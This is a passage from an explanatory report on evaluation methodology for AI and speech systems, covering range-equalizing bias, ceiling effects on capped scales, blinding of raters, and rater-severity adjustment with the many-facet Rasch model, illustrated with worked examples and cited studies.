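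Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the systems by these scores. They then ran four new tests with only the best 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%, using 200 new listeners who each took part in only one test. If the ratings were absolute, removing the weaker systems would have left the others' scores unchanged. But some scores fell by about a point:

| Systems in the test | Largest fall in a system's score | Statistically significant differences among the top 11 |
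|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | – | 2 |
| 93 (best 50%) | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 (best 25%) | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 (best 12%) | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 (best 6%) | 1.28 | 25 |

In the original test, no listener gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. The system that fell by 1.28 points, nearly a third of the scale's range, was a 2011 entry to the Blizzard Challenge, a regular speech synthesis contest. It had scored 4.12 among the 187 systems, so it went from slightly better than "good" to slightly worse than "fair".

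Listeners only partly stretched their ratings to fill the scale. They still gave high ratings more often than low ones, even though they hadn't heard any of the poor systems. Cooper and Yamagishi take this as a sign that listeners kept some sense of absolute quality. The best systems also had little room to rise, and the largest increase was only 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook recording.

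The listeners' native language, as well as the range of quality, may have contributed to the falls, because the original listeners were native speakers of Japanese and the new ones were native speakers of English. But the 2011 entry fell by 0.89 points in the 23-system test and by 1.28 in the 11-system test, and English speakers took both. The change of language therefore can't explain the further fall of 0.39, though the two tests had different listeners. The largest fall also did not grow steadily as the tests became narrower. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that a system might lose up to about a point however much the range is narrowed.

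Narrowing the range helped listeners distinguish more of the top systems from each other. The order of those systems also changed considerably. The rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.83 in the 93-system test and only 0.31 in the 11-system test. However, the systems that swapped places had not differed significantly in the original test. Cooper and Yamagishi therefore recommend a narrow range for telling similar systems apart, but warn that it can magnify small differences and give low scores to good systems.

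Comparisons of leading AI models usually cover a narrow range of quality. Suppose a rater scores five strong models and gives the weakest a 4 out of 10. The score might mean that its answers are poor, or only that the other four models' answers are better.

### Old systems beside new ones

As technology improves, researchers may unintentionally narrow the range of quality in their tests, because they compare each new system with other recent ones. Cooper and Yamagishi point to Tacotron 2, a speech system from Google researchers, which scored 4.53 in the original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They warn that a direct comparison isn't valid because the tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, configurations, vocoders (the components that produce the final sound) and rating-scale steps. The drop only suggests that listeners may have come to judge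 the system more harshly as its competitors improved.

In a more controlled comparison, Le Maguer, King and Harte's *Back to the Future* (2022) had listeners rate leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, one for each type of technology, alongside four modern systems. The modern systems sounded more natural than the old ones, though still less natural than human speech. The old systems' scores fell by a full point from 2013, and adding better systems also brought those scores closer together. By Cooper and Yamagishi's account, the three old systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared.

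People's expectations of synthetic speech may also have risen between 2013 and 2022, so the rerun alone doesn't prove that the modern systems caused the fall. The same researchers later ran four more experiments. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the research centre where two of them work, reports that scores were sensitive to the presence of both better and worse systems. This supports the explanation that the comparison set affects scores, though expectations may too.

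Rankings seem to change less than scores when the test setting changes. In their 2021 test, Cooper and Yamagishi compared their new scores with the original results for ten groups of systems, most of them from a single year's contest. The correlation was at least 0.91 in every group, but the new scores for the 2011 Blizzard systems typically differed from the originals by about three-quarters of a point. An AI developer can therefore learn more from a new test that includes both the old and the new model than from comparing the new model's score with the old model's earlier one.

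### Why fixed examples do not fully prevent it

Giving raters the same few examples in every test, as a fixed point of comparison, does not always keep their scores stable. Audio researchers use such examples in a method called MUSHRA, where listeners hear several systems together with a reference sample and one or more anchor samples whose quality stays the same. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which the anchors did not change, but scores still shifted depending on whether the other samples were mostly good or mostly bad.

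Verbal labels on the scale don't solve the problem either. Balyka and Zielinski (2025) had more than 120 untrained listeners use scales with and without labels to rate two sets of audio, each with a very uneven mix of quality. The mix distorted the scale more than the labels did. Zielinski (2016) had already concluded in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* that these rating methods are inherently relative. He advised researchers not to interpret a numerical score by the word beside it, so a 4 next to "good" is not evidence that listeners thought the sound was good.

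Fixed examples may still reduce the bias. ADAPT reports that Le Maguer and colleagues recommend MUSHRA over mean opinion scores until something better is available. Raters of AI outputs may also behave differently from listeners. Someone scoring a ten-page research plan can check it against a written requirement, whereas a short recording is easy to judge on a quick impression. Checking against a requirement might make scores depend less on the other outputs, but evidence from audio can't establish this.

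### How capped scores distort later analysis

A ceiling can make an improvement appear to work better for one model than for another. Suppose a developer gives two models a fact-checking tool that adds 1.5 points of true quality to each. The weaker model goes from 8 to 9.5 and the stronger one from 9.5 to 11. By the earlier calculation, their recorded gains are 1.18 and 0.65, and the 0.53-point difference comes entirely from the ceiling.

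Economists call this comparison of two changes "difference in differences". *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) calls the method problematic for limited outcomes, such as counts and categories, and recommends models designed for the type of outcome. For ratings in ordered categories, *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) proposes an estimator that expresses an effect as a change in the probability of each response.

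Using probabilities avoids treating a capped mean as a measure of quality, but the comparison still depends on the choice of measure. In the fact-checking example, the share of answers that score 10 rises by 28 percentage points for the weaker model and 38 for the stronger one, so by that measure the tool seems to help the stronger model more. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before seeing the scores.

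A ceiling can also make an even-handed rater look biased. Suppose a second rater is exactly one point more lenient than the first towards both versions 1 and 2. The first rater's means are 7.94 and 9.12, a difference of 1.18, while the second rater's are 8.77 and 9.62, a difference of only 0.85. The cap cuts off more of the lenient rater's extra point for version 2 because more of that version's answers are already near the top. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the lenient rater is biased against version 2.

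*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI models encourage one-sided emotional attachment to them, provides a real example from the bottom of a scale. Two AI judges scored the models' responses, but one rarely gave a 0, so responses in the control condition averaged 1.21 from that judge and 0.29 from the other. Each test subtracted the control score from the treatment score, so the higher control scores weakened or reversed some effects. In one set of 24 comparisons, eight effects were negative under the judge that rarely gave a 0, and one was negative under the other. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so *CoMPASS* relies on the ranking and treats the size of the effects as specific to each judge.

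A ceiling does not explain every odd pattern near the top of a scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether seeing earlier scores influences AI judges. Scores on a five-point rubric tended to fall, and they fell more when they started near the top. A ceiling was not a sufficient explanation, even though a score at the maximum can only go down, because scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and task that were not at the ceiling. The average change across those 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

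Rounding causes a related problem even away from the ends of the scale. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models treat combinations of identities, such as gender and religion, differently from what the separate effects of each identity would predict. They built 150 artificial datasets in which identities did not interact. On continuous scores, their method raised an average of 0.09 false alarms per dataset. After they rounded the scores to a questionnaire scale, it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, against a target of 5%. The published alternatives they tried did so in at least 73%. Rounding can create an apparent interaction because a small change can move one answer to the next score and leave another unchanged.

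Statistical models such as Tobit, which treats a maximum score as "this much or more", can recover some of the information lost at a ceiling. In the worked example, 75% of version 3's answers scored 10. If quality follows a bell curve, the true mean must be 0.67 standard deviations above 10. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about 1 point, which gives the correct value of 11. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used this method in an experiment on whether personalised AI-written scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. In its second study, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates of the effect were larger than the ordinary ones.

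Correcting scores for a cap requires assuming how quality is distributed above it, which the capped scores can't reveal. The correction also fails when every output gets a 10, because any sufficiently high mean would fit. It is better to collect scores that leave room above the best outputs.

### What the remedies cost

Harder tasks are the most direct remedy for a ceiling. In the worked example, tasks that lower the quality of every answer by three points would produce recorded means of 5.0, 6.5 and 7.94, with gains of 1.50 and 1.44, close to the true 1.5. To compare new versions with older ones, however, the evaluator has to run the older versions on the new tasks and pay raters to score their answers, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn those versions. The new tasks may also test different abilities, so progress on them isn't necessarily a continuation of progress on the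 old ones.

Adding points to a scale helps only if raters use them to separate outputs that used to share the top score. A rater who gave version 3's answers 10 out of 10 because they met every requirement will give the same answers 100 out of 100. According to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), research on human ratings is inconclusive about whether more points are better.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order. The reliability of the group's average was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging twelve people's scores shrinks the differences in reliability between the scales. By the standard formula for undoing the averaging, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63.

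This is weak evidence against ten-point scales. The dip at 0–10 came almost entirely from the six men, while the six women were about as consistent on 0–10 as on 0–5. The students could also use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the numerical range rather than the number of available scores. Overall, the students and six AI judges agreed most on 0–5, at 0.853, but on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, they agreed most on 0–10.

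Changing only the numbers at the ends of a scale can change the results. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* describes an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the verbal labels were the same. An evaluator who changes scales between two model versions therefore can't convert the old scores just by multiplying them. Using fewer points makes it easier to describe every score in the rubric but produces more ties. A scale with only "fail", "pass" and "excellent" can't distinguish between most outputs once most of them are excellent.

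Analytic criteria can help when a model has reached the top of the scale on some qualities but not on others. For example, a medical answer might be fluent and polite but omit a drug interaction. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that when AI models rated themselves, how often they reached the limit of the scale varied with the criterion. Their confidence ratings were at the maximum of 10 in 37.3% of cases, but their effort ratings reached the equivalent limit in only 6.0%.

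Scoring several criteria takes longer and doesn't prevent the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences each score. Averaging the scores can also hide progress on the criterion where a model can still improve. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and a model already scores 10 out of 10 on three. A two-point improvement on the fourth raises the average by only half a point. Evaluators should report the criteria separately and expect some scores to reach the maximum as models improve.

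A scale can reserve its highest score for something that current models can't do. On Anthropic's uplift scale, for example, the top score requires matching a world-leading expert. This gives raters a reason not to award the top score to an output just because it is the best they have seen that day. But most current outputs may then fall in the lower part of the scale, where raters again have few scores to choose from. Raters may also disagree about a standard that they have never seen an output meet.

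The audio studies suggest that raters would still stretch such a scale to some extent. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), in which AI models rated outcomes from −50 to +50, proposes repeating the ratings once on a wider or unlimited scale and once on a scale with fixed reference examples at its ends. If the pattern of results stays the same in both, the limits of the original scale probably did not produce it. Its researchers have not yet run this check.

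Keeping the same mix of comparison outputs in every session would address range-equalizing bias more directly, but raters would have to keep reading old and weak outputs, which takes time away from new ones. A wide mix also makes the best models harder to tell apart, as it did for the top 11 speech systems. An evaluator with enough money could run a wide test to track progress over the years and a narrow one to choose between current models. Comparing two outputs at a time has no maximum score, but it doesn't show whether either output is good enough to use.

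## What raters do when they know which model they are scoring

Raters who see that a transcript comes from a company's newest model already expect something of it, and that expectation can affect which mistakes they notice and whether they give a borderline answer a 7 or an 8. Blinding means hiding an output's model, version, session and experimental condition from the rater. Most of the evidence on how much blinding matters comes from medicine and animal research, along with newer experiments on text labelled as AI-generated.

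### The experimental condition and the hypothesis

Some medical trials use two assessors for the same patients, one who knows which patients received the treatment and one who doesn't. Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials in three reviews, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* presents the results together. On subjective rating scales, unblinded assessors made treatments look better by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, their odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of blinded assessors, where 1 would mean no bias and a lower value means the unblinded assessors favored the treatment.

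If the scores for a model's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations is about a third of a point. That would account for more than 40% of the 0.8-point gain between March and June in the earlier example.

*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that unblinded assessors tended to over-rate treated patients rather than under-rate untreated ones. An evaluator who believes in a new training method might similarly inflate the scores of models trained with it while scoring the others fairly.

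Comparisons between separate blinded and unblinded trials give a weaker result. Moustgaard (2020) found no evidence of an average difference across 142 meta-analyses. *The impact of blinding on trial results* concluded, with low certainty, that trials with unblinded assessors may exaggerate benefits. Its certainty was moderate only for yes-or-no outcomes that both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged within the same trial. Within-trial comparisons are few but more convincing, because separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding.

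The type of outcome matters too. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found a negligible effect in analyses that combined objective and subjective outcomes. A rater who records whether a program passes its tests has little room for bias, unlike one who judges whether a research plan is insightful.

Knowing the condition should matter only if the rater has a view about which condition ought to do better. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, created such views deliberately. Veterinary students scored the same animal videos twice, slightly altered so that they wouldn't recognize the repeats, and received false information about the animals one of those times. They saw a higher ratio of positive to negative interactions among pigs supposedly bred for good social behavior. They scored cattle as panting more when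 they believed the day was 5°C warmer than it was. They also saw more positive emotions in hens they thought came from an organic farm, and the size of this bias was related to their opinions of organic farming.

The observers were students in a practical class, and more experienced ones might do better. Still, scoring the emotions of hens is uncomfortably similar to scoring signs of distress in a chatbot, where the only coder may be the person who proposed the hypothesis.

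### The model's name

A model's reputation can raise or lower its scores when raters know its name. There is little direct evidence on how people rate text under real model names. In a related experiment in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked British participants to choose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were in fact GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy ratings, those who chose the five-star model reported a median satisfaction of 6.00 and a median quality of 5.33, compared with 5.33 and 5.00 for those who chose the three-star model.

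The stars probably shaped those opinions, but the participants picked their own model, so those willing to give up performance to save energy may have been harder to please from the start.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot under four labelling conditions. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

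*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge texts with no model names, true names and false names. With false names, Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that real names make it hard to separate a judge's preference for itself from the effect of a model's reputation. Human raters don't have this self-preference, but those who work for a model's developer have a stake in the result.

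### Text that the rater knows is by an AI

Knowing that an AI wrote a text usually lowers the score raters give it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. Participants chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that the AI passage was marked as human. The passages were identical in all three conditions, so the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels came from the labels. For 13 AI judges, the difference was 34.3 points.

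In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when people believed an AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the effect. People seemed to rate the writing lower because they thought it less authentic, and authenticity may matter less in a laboratory protocol than in a poem.

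The effect of an AI label varies with the material. In *Human or machine?*, translations labelled as AI work averaged 12.35 out of 15 for quality and those labelled as human work averaged 13.67, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that labels made no significant difference to how far political messages changed readers' views. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions lower when they were labelled as ChatGPT's work, but mean ratings were all between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7, so a ceiling effect may have hidden part of the difference.

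How noticeable the label is may also matter. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found that the label had no significant effect on the rated quality of relationship advice in their first experiment, where 288 of 931 participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions. In the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page, with an icon. Advice with the human label averaged 3.91 out of 5, against 3.60 with the AI label.

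A constant penalty for AI text cancels out when an evaluator compares two models, because both lose the same amount, but it puts a model at a disadvantage in a comparison with a human expert. The penalty could also shrink as people get used to AI writing, which would make an unchanged model seem to improve.

### Newer versions and earlier scores

In two radiology studies, readers scored more progression in joint damage when they knew which X-rays came later. In *Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency*, two experienced readers scored X-rays of 62 patients taken at five points over 11 years, both in the known order and shuffled. Damage scores rose by 3.8 points a year on average, and they rose 0.4 points a year faster when the readers knew the order. AuntMinnie's *Ordered x-ray reads prove more sensitive for OA progression than paired reading* describes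 a result in the same direction from 20 patients with osteoarthritis.

The rheumatoid arthritis researchers nevertheless recommend reading X-rays in order. Knowing the order reduced the standard error of the yearly change from 0.35 to 0.30, so a trial would need about a quarter fewer patients. This trade-off is reasonable in a drug trial because readers who know the order but not the treatment should add a similar extra rise to both groups, and most of it cancels when researchers compare the groups. An evaluator who compares version 1 of a model with version 2 is measuring the change itself and has no second group, so any bias from knowing the order stays in the result.

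A rater's earlier scores could bias later ones in either direction. Someone who sees that version 1 got a 7 may give version 2 a 7 to be consistent, which hides a real change, or may add a point because version 2 is newer. Remembered scores also interfere with checks for drift, because a rater who recalls giving an answer a 7 in March can repeat that score when rating the same answer in June.

### How expectation combines with drift

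Consider five versions of a model whose answers are all equally good. The rater's standard loosens by 0.1 points with each release, as it might when rating gets easier with practice. The rater also expects each version to score half a point more than the last, and gives that expectation a weight of 40%:

score = 0.6 × apparent quality + 0.4 × (previous score + 0.5)

Apparent quality is what the answers deserve by the rater's current standard. Starting from 7.00, the mean scores are:

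| Version | Drift only | Expectation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 7.10 | 7.20 | 7.26 |
| 3 | 7.20 | 7.28 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 7.30 | 7.31 | 7.55 |
| 5 | 7.40 | 7.32 | 7.66 |

The rise soon levels off with expectation alone because the unchanged answers keep pulling the score back. Scores keep climbing when both effects are present, as each inflated score raises the next expectation, and the model seems to have gained two-thirds of a point over four releases. The 40% weight is illustrative, and the true weight probably varies by rater.

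As with shared drift, averaging more unblinded raters doesn't remove an expectation they all took from the same release announcement. Suppose this expectation adds an average of 0.3 points to version 2's score, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between raters. With 16 raters, the average bias is still 0.3 points and its standard error is only 0.1, so two equally good versions could easily show a statistically significant difference.

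Good agreement does not prevent bias from unblinded rating. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review of rating scales, the trial with the largest bias used a scale with a reported agreement coefficient of 0.87. Analysts also cannot reliably remove the bias afterwards, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*.

### How to blind long outputs

Most of the procedure comes from medical imaging, where readers also have to compare complicated material from different dates. For AI outputs it could work as follows:

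1. One person runs the models and keeps the key that links each output to its source, and other people do the scoring. Surgical researchers have split roles in a similar way. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a surgeon who inserted a catheter and then handed over to a technician, who delivered the treatment or withheld it.
2. The person with the key removes model and company names, version numbers, dates, file names and any remark in which the model identifies itself.
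3. The same person puts headings, bullet points and bold type into one common format, unless the rubric scores presentation. Paraphrasing would hide more of the style but could change the quality. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), a study of brand bias in AI search, kept a rewritten page only if its numbers were unchanged, its length was within 15% of the original and another AI model found no fact added or removed.
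4. Outputs from all versions and dates go into one pool in random order. *Assessment of radiographic progression in the spines of patients with ankylosing spondylitis* did this with X-rays from two separate groups of patients. If a June batch contains only version 2, removing its name achieves little, so the batch needs some older outputs too. In *Increased frequency of intermetatarsal and submetatarsal bursitis in early rheumatoid arthritis*, researchers mixed 20 patients' scans with those of healthy people so that the raters couldn't assume that everyone in the batch was healthy.
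5. Each output gets a new code at every session, and raters cannot see earlier scores. *Reproducibility and sensitivity to change of various methods* followed this rule for X-rays. Its readers also waited at least 15 days before a second reading and worked for no more than two hours without a break.
6. Raters learn the rubric but not the hypothesis. For one exercise in *Expert agreement confirms that negative changes in hand and foot radiographs*, the two readers did not know that the study was about whether damaged joints can repair themselves.
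7. Raters submit all their scores before anyone opens the key.

### Recognizable style and live conversations

An output can reveal which model wrote it even when the name is hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank answers to 200 medical questions, and the judges favored their own models' answers. Showing them the names reduced this preference by only about 8%, so most of it must have come from the answers themselves, perhaps from their style or formatting. A person who uses one model every day may also recognize phrases it often uses, but we can't infer how often this happens from results with AI judges. Longer outputs contain more clues. Removing every clue would require rewriting the output, so raters would no longer be scoring the original text.

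Blinding is harder when raters hold the conversation themselves. They choose the questions, may know which model is answering, and can influence what it writes. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers led users to expect a caring, neutral or manipulative chatbot. Most users reported an experience that matched the expectation. According to Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, a chatbot based on GPT-3 also became more positive towards people who thought it was caring. This did not happen with ELIZA, a simple rule-based program.

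In such cases, a blinded second rater who reads the transcript can correct only part of the problem, because the first person's expectations have already influenced the transcript. Medical evidence also suggests that participants are more easily swayed than observers. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations in their own reports, more than twice the figure for unblinded assessors on rating scales. It is better to assign models at random behind a plain interface, so that the person asking the questions doesn't know which one is answering.

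### Asking raters to guess the source

An evaluator can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess where each output came from and to say how sure they are and why. *The Popular Get More Popular* used a version of this check on four AI models, asking them which real brand a product page belonged to after replacing all the names on the page.

If 100 outputs come equally from two versions, raters who guess at random which version produced each one will get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. More than 60 correct guesses would suggest that the raters can tell the versions apart. It is best to ask for the guesses after scoring is finished, because raters who expect the question may look for clues.

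Raters can also be wrong about the source of what they are scoring. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an AI wrote every message, but 39% of readers who saw no label believed a person had written theirs, and 31% believed an AI had. A rater who is only guessing may still give higher scores to whichever version they believe is new. If the guesses are unrelated to the true source, this adds noise to the comparison but doesn't favor either version.

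Correct guesses don't always mean that blinding failed. If version 2 is better, a rater can identify it from the quality of its answers, and the high scores are deserved. A rater who explains a guess with "it caught the error in the second table" probably recognized quality, while "it always opens with that phrase" suggests style. For a clearer answer, the evaluator can attach version labels at random to a small set of outputs, as Haverals and Martin did with authorship, and tell the raters afterwards that the labels were random. Any systematic difference in scores between the labels measures how much those raters' expectations affect their scoring.

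## The many-facet Rasch model

Blinding keeps a rater's expectations about an AI model out of the scores, but it doesn't correct for how harsh the rater is. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's harshness and the score each output would have received from an average rater. Linacre set it out in 1989, and language testers have used it widely since. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from writing tests, though researchers have recently applied the method to human ratings of AI summaries and chatbot conversations.

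### From pass or fail to a scale of scores

Georg Rasch's original model dealt with test questions that a person gets either right or wrong. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, describe it as a model in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In terms of odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, it is:

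ln(odds of success) = ability − difficulty

The natural logarithm of the odds is measured in logits. At 0 logits the chance of success is 50%, at 1 logit it is 73%, and at 2 logits it is 88%. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

A scale from 1 to 4 has three steps, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. The many-facet model treats each step like a question that the output can pass or fail, and it adds the rater to the equation:

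ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

Here P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion; factual accuracy, for example, may be harder than fluency. Severity is how much the rater lowers the odds of the higher score. The threshold is how hard it is to get from score k−1 to score k. Outputs, criteria and raters are the "facets" that give the model its name.

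The equation contains only differences, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe chapter for language testers, Eckes sets the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero and makes the thresholds add up to zero. A rater with a severity of +0.5 is then half a logit harsher than the average of that panel.

### Two raters and one output

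For example, a scale from 1 to 4 might have thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. If a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 scores an output of quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0, quality minus difficulty minus severity is 1 − 0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Subtracting each threshold in turn gives log-odds of 3.0, 1.5 and 0 for the three steps.

To get probabilities, we convert the log-odds back to odds, which are 20.1, 4.48 and 1. If a score of 1 has a weight of 1, a score of 2 has a weight of 20.1, a score of 3 has 20.1 × 4.48 = 90.0, and a score of 4 has 90.0 × 1 = 90.0. Dividing each weight by the total of 201.1 gives the lenient rater's column in this table:

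| Score | Lenient rater (−0.5) | Average rater (0) | Severe rater (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 18.4% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 49.9% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 44.8% | 30.3% | 17.9% |
| Expected score | 3.34 | 3.09 | 2.80 |

The same output is worth about half a point more from the lenient rater than from the severe one.

The analyst can also work backwards from scores to quality. Suppose the lenient rater scores many answers from system A, with a mean of 3.34, and the severe rater scores many answers from system B, with a mean of 2.80. Assume for simplicity that answers from the same system are equally good. An expected score of 3.34 requires a difference of 1.5 between quality and severity, so system A's quality is 1.5 + (−0.5) = 1. For system B, the difference is 0.5, so its quality is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The systems are therefore equally good, and both get an adjusted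 score of 3.09, which is what an average rater would have given them.

A rater's severity is constant in logits, but it changes scores by fewer points near the top of the scale, where there is little room left. For an output of quality 4, the two raters' expected scores are 3.95 and 3.87, a gap of only 0.08 points. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every lenient score would therefore not have the same effect as the model's adjustment. Because the model accounts for the smaller gap, it can avoid the mistake described earlier, in which a ceiling made an even-handed lenient rater look biased against the better version.

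Adjusting for rater severity can make a difference even when the raters are trained. The Council of Europe chapter analyses a German-language writing test with 18 raters, whose severities spanned 4.64 logits. After adjustment for the quality of the essays each had read, the harshest rater's average was 3.00 and the most lenient rater's was 4.23, on a scale from 2 to 5. The two harshest raters scored one candidate, whose raw average of 4.33 rounded to level 4 but whose adjusted average of 4.84 rounded to level 5. Adjustment changed the level of 17.3% of candidates.

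If every rater scores every output on every criterion, the model ranks the outputs in the same order as their raw totals, because a harsh rater lowers every total. Adjusting for rater severity is therefore useful mainly when different raters score different outputs.

### Which raters can be compared

Even then, some outputs have to be shared. A design is connected when overlapping scores link every rater to every other rater, directly or through a chain. In the following table, four raters score eight outputs in two different ways:

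| Rater | Outputs scored (connected) | Outputs scored (not connected) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| D | 7, 8, 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

In the connected design, A and B share output 3, B and C share output 5, C and D share output 7, and D and A share output 1. The other design has 16 scores instead of 12, and every output has two raters, but A and B share no outputs with C and D. If we made A and B one logit more severe and outputs 1 to 4 one logit better, the model would predict exactly the same scores. So we cannot tell whether outputs 1 to 4 are better than the others or had more lenient raters.

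The Facets program will still produce numbers from such data, but they are only one of infinitely many equally likely solutions, according to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page of the program's manual. Using raw averages instead doesn't avoid the problem, because raw scores treat all judges as equally severe, as *Judging Plans and Facets* points out.

Disconnected designs can happen by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes rating plans in which raters work in pairs and should change partners at every session, but may never do so without supervision. In AI evaluation, a design is disconnected if one team scores version 1 and another team scores version 2. The chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 each rated only their own scenario, so the Rasch model couldn't compare any of the chemists from those ratings alone.

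The repair can require little extra scoring. In the German writing test, one rater scored two extra essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups that could not be compared with each other. Links that rest on very few shared outputs are risky, though, because a careless score on one of them distorts the comparison between all the raters on either side of the link. Errors also add up along a chain of links. If the comparison between each pair of neighbouring raters has a standard error of 1 logit, a comparison across three links has a standard error of about 1.7 logits.

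### Severe raters and erratic raters

An evaluator can correct for a rater who is always half a logit too harsh, but not for one who is harsh and lenient at random. Fit statistics help tell them apart by comparing each score with the score the model expects, given the output's quality, the criterion and the rater's severity. The two usual ones are:

outfit = average of [(score − expected score)² / variance]

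infit = sum of (score − expected score)² / sum of variances

The variance is how much the model expects that score to vary by chance. Both statistics should be close to 1. Higher values mean the rater's scores are more erratic than expected, and lower values mean they are too predictable.

Outfit is very sensitive to a single unexpected score. Suppose the lenient rater from the example scores 19 outputs of quality 1 with the expected amount of variation, then gives a 2 to an output of quality 4. The expected score for that output was 3.95, with a variance of only 0.047, so the squared error divided by the variance is about 81. Outfit for the 20 scores rises to 5.0, while infit rises only to 1.4. A high outfit with a moderate infit is therefore a reason to look for one or two odd scores, which may be typing errors, before retraining the rater.

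Linacre suggested that infit values between 0.5 and 1.5 are adequate for useful measurement, but other researchers prefer a range of about 0.7 to 1.3. In the German writing test, the 18 raters' infit values ranged from 0.75 to 1.39, even though the raters differed greatly in severity. McNamara (1996) concluded from results like these that training should aim to make raters consistent, and that testers should accept stable differences in severity and correct for them statistically.

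Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, also found that raters of AI were consistent but differed in severity. They analysed safety ratings of 100 chatbot conversations by five people, who answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to questions about harm. Higher scores meant more harm, so a "severe" rater was one who was reluctant to report it. Infit was between 0.89 and 1.16, but severity covered 2.49 logits, so the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers differed by a factor of about 12 between the most and least severe raters. Pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Niu and colleagues argue that such consistent disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in what people consider harmful. If so, adjusting for differences in severity would remove information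 that the evaluator wanted.

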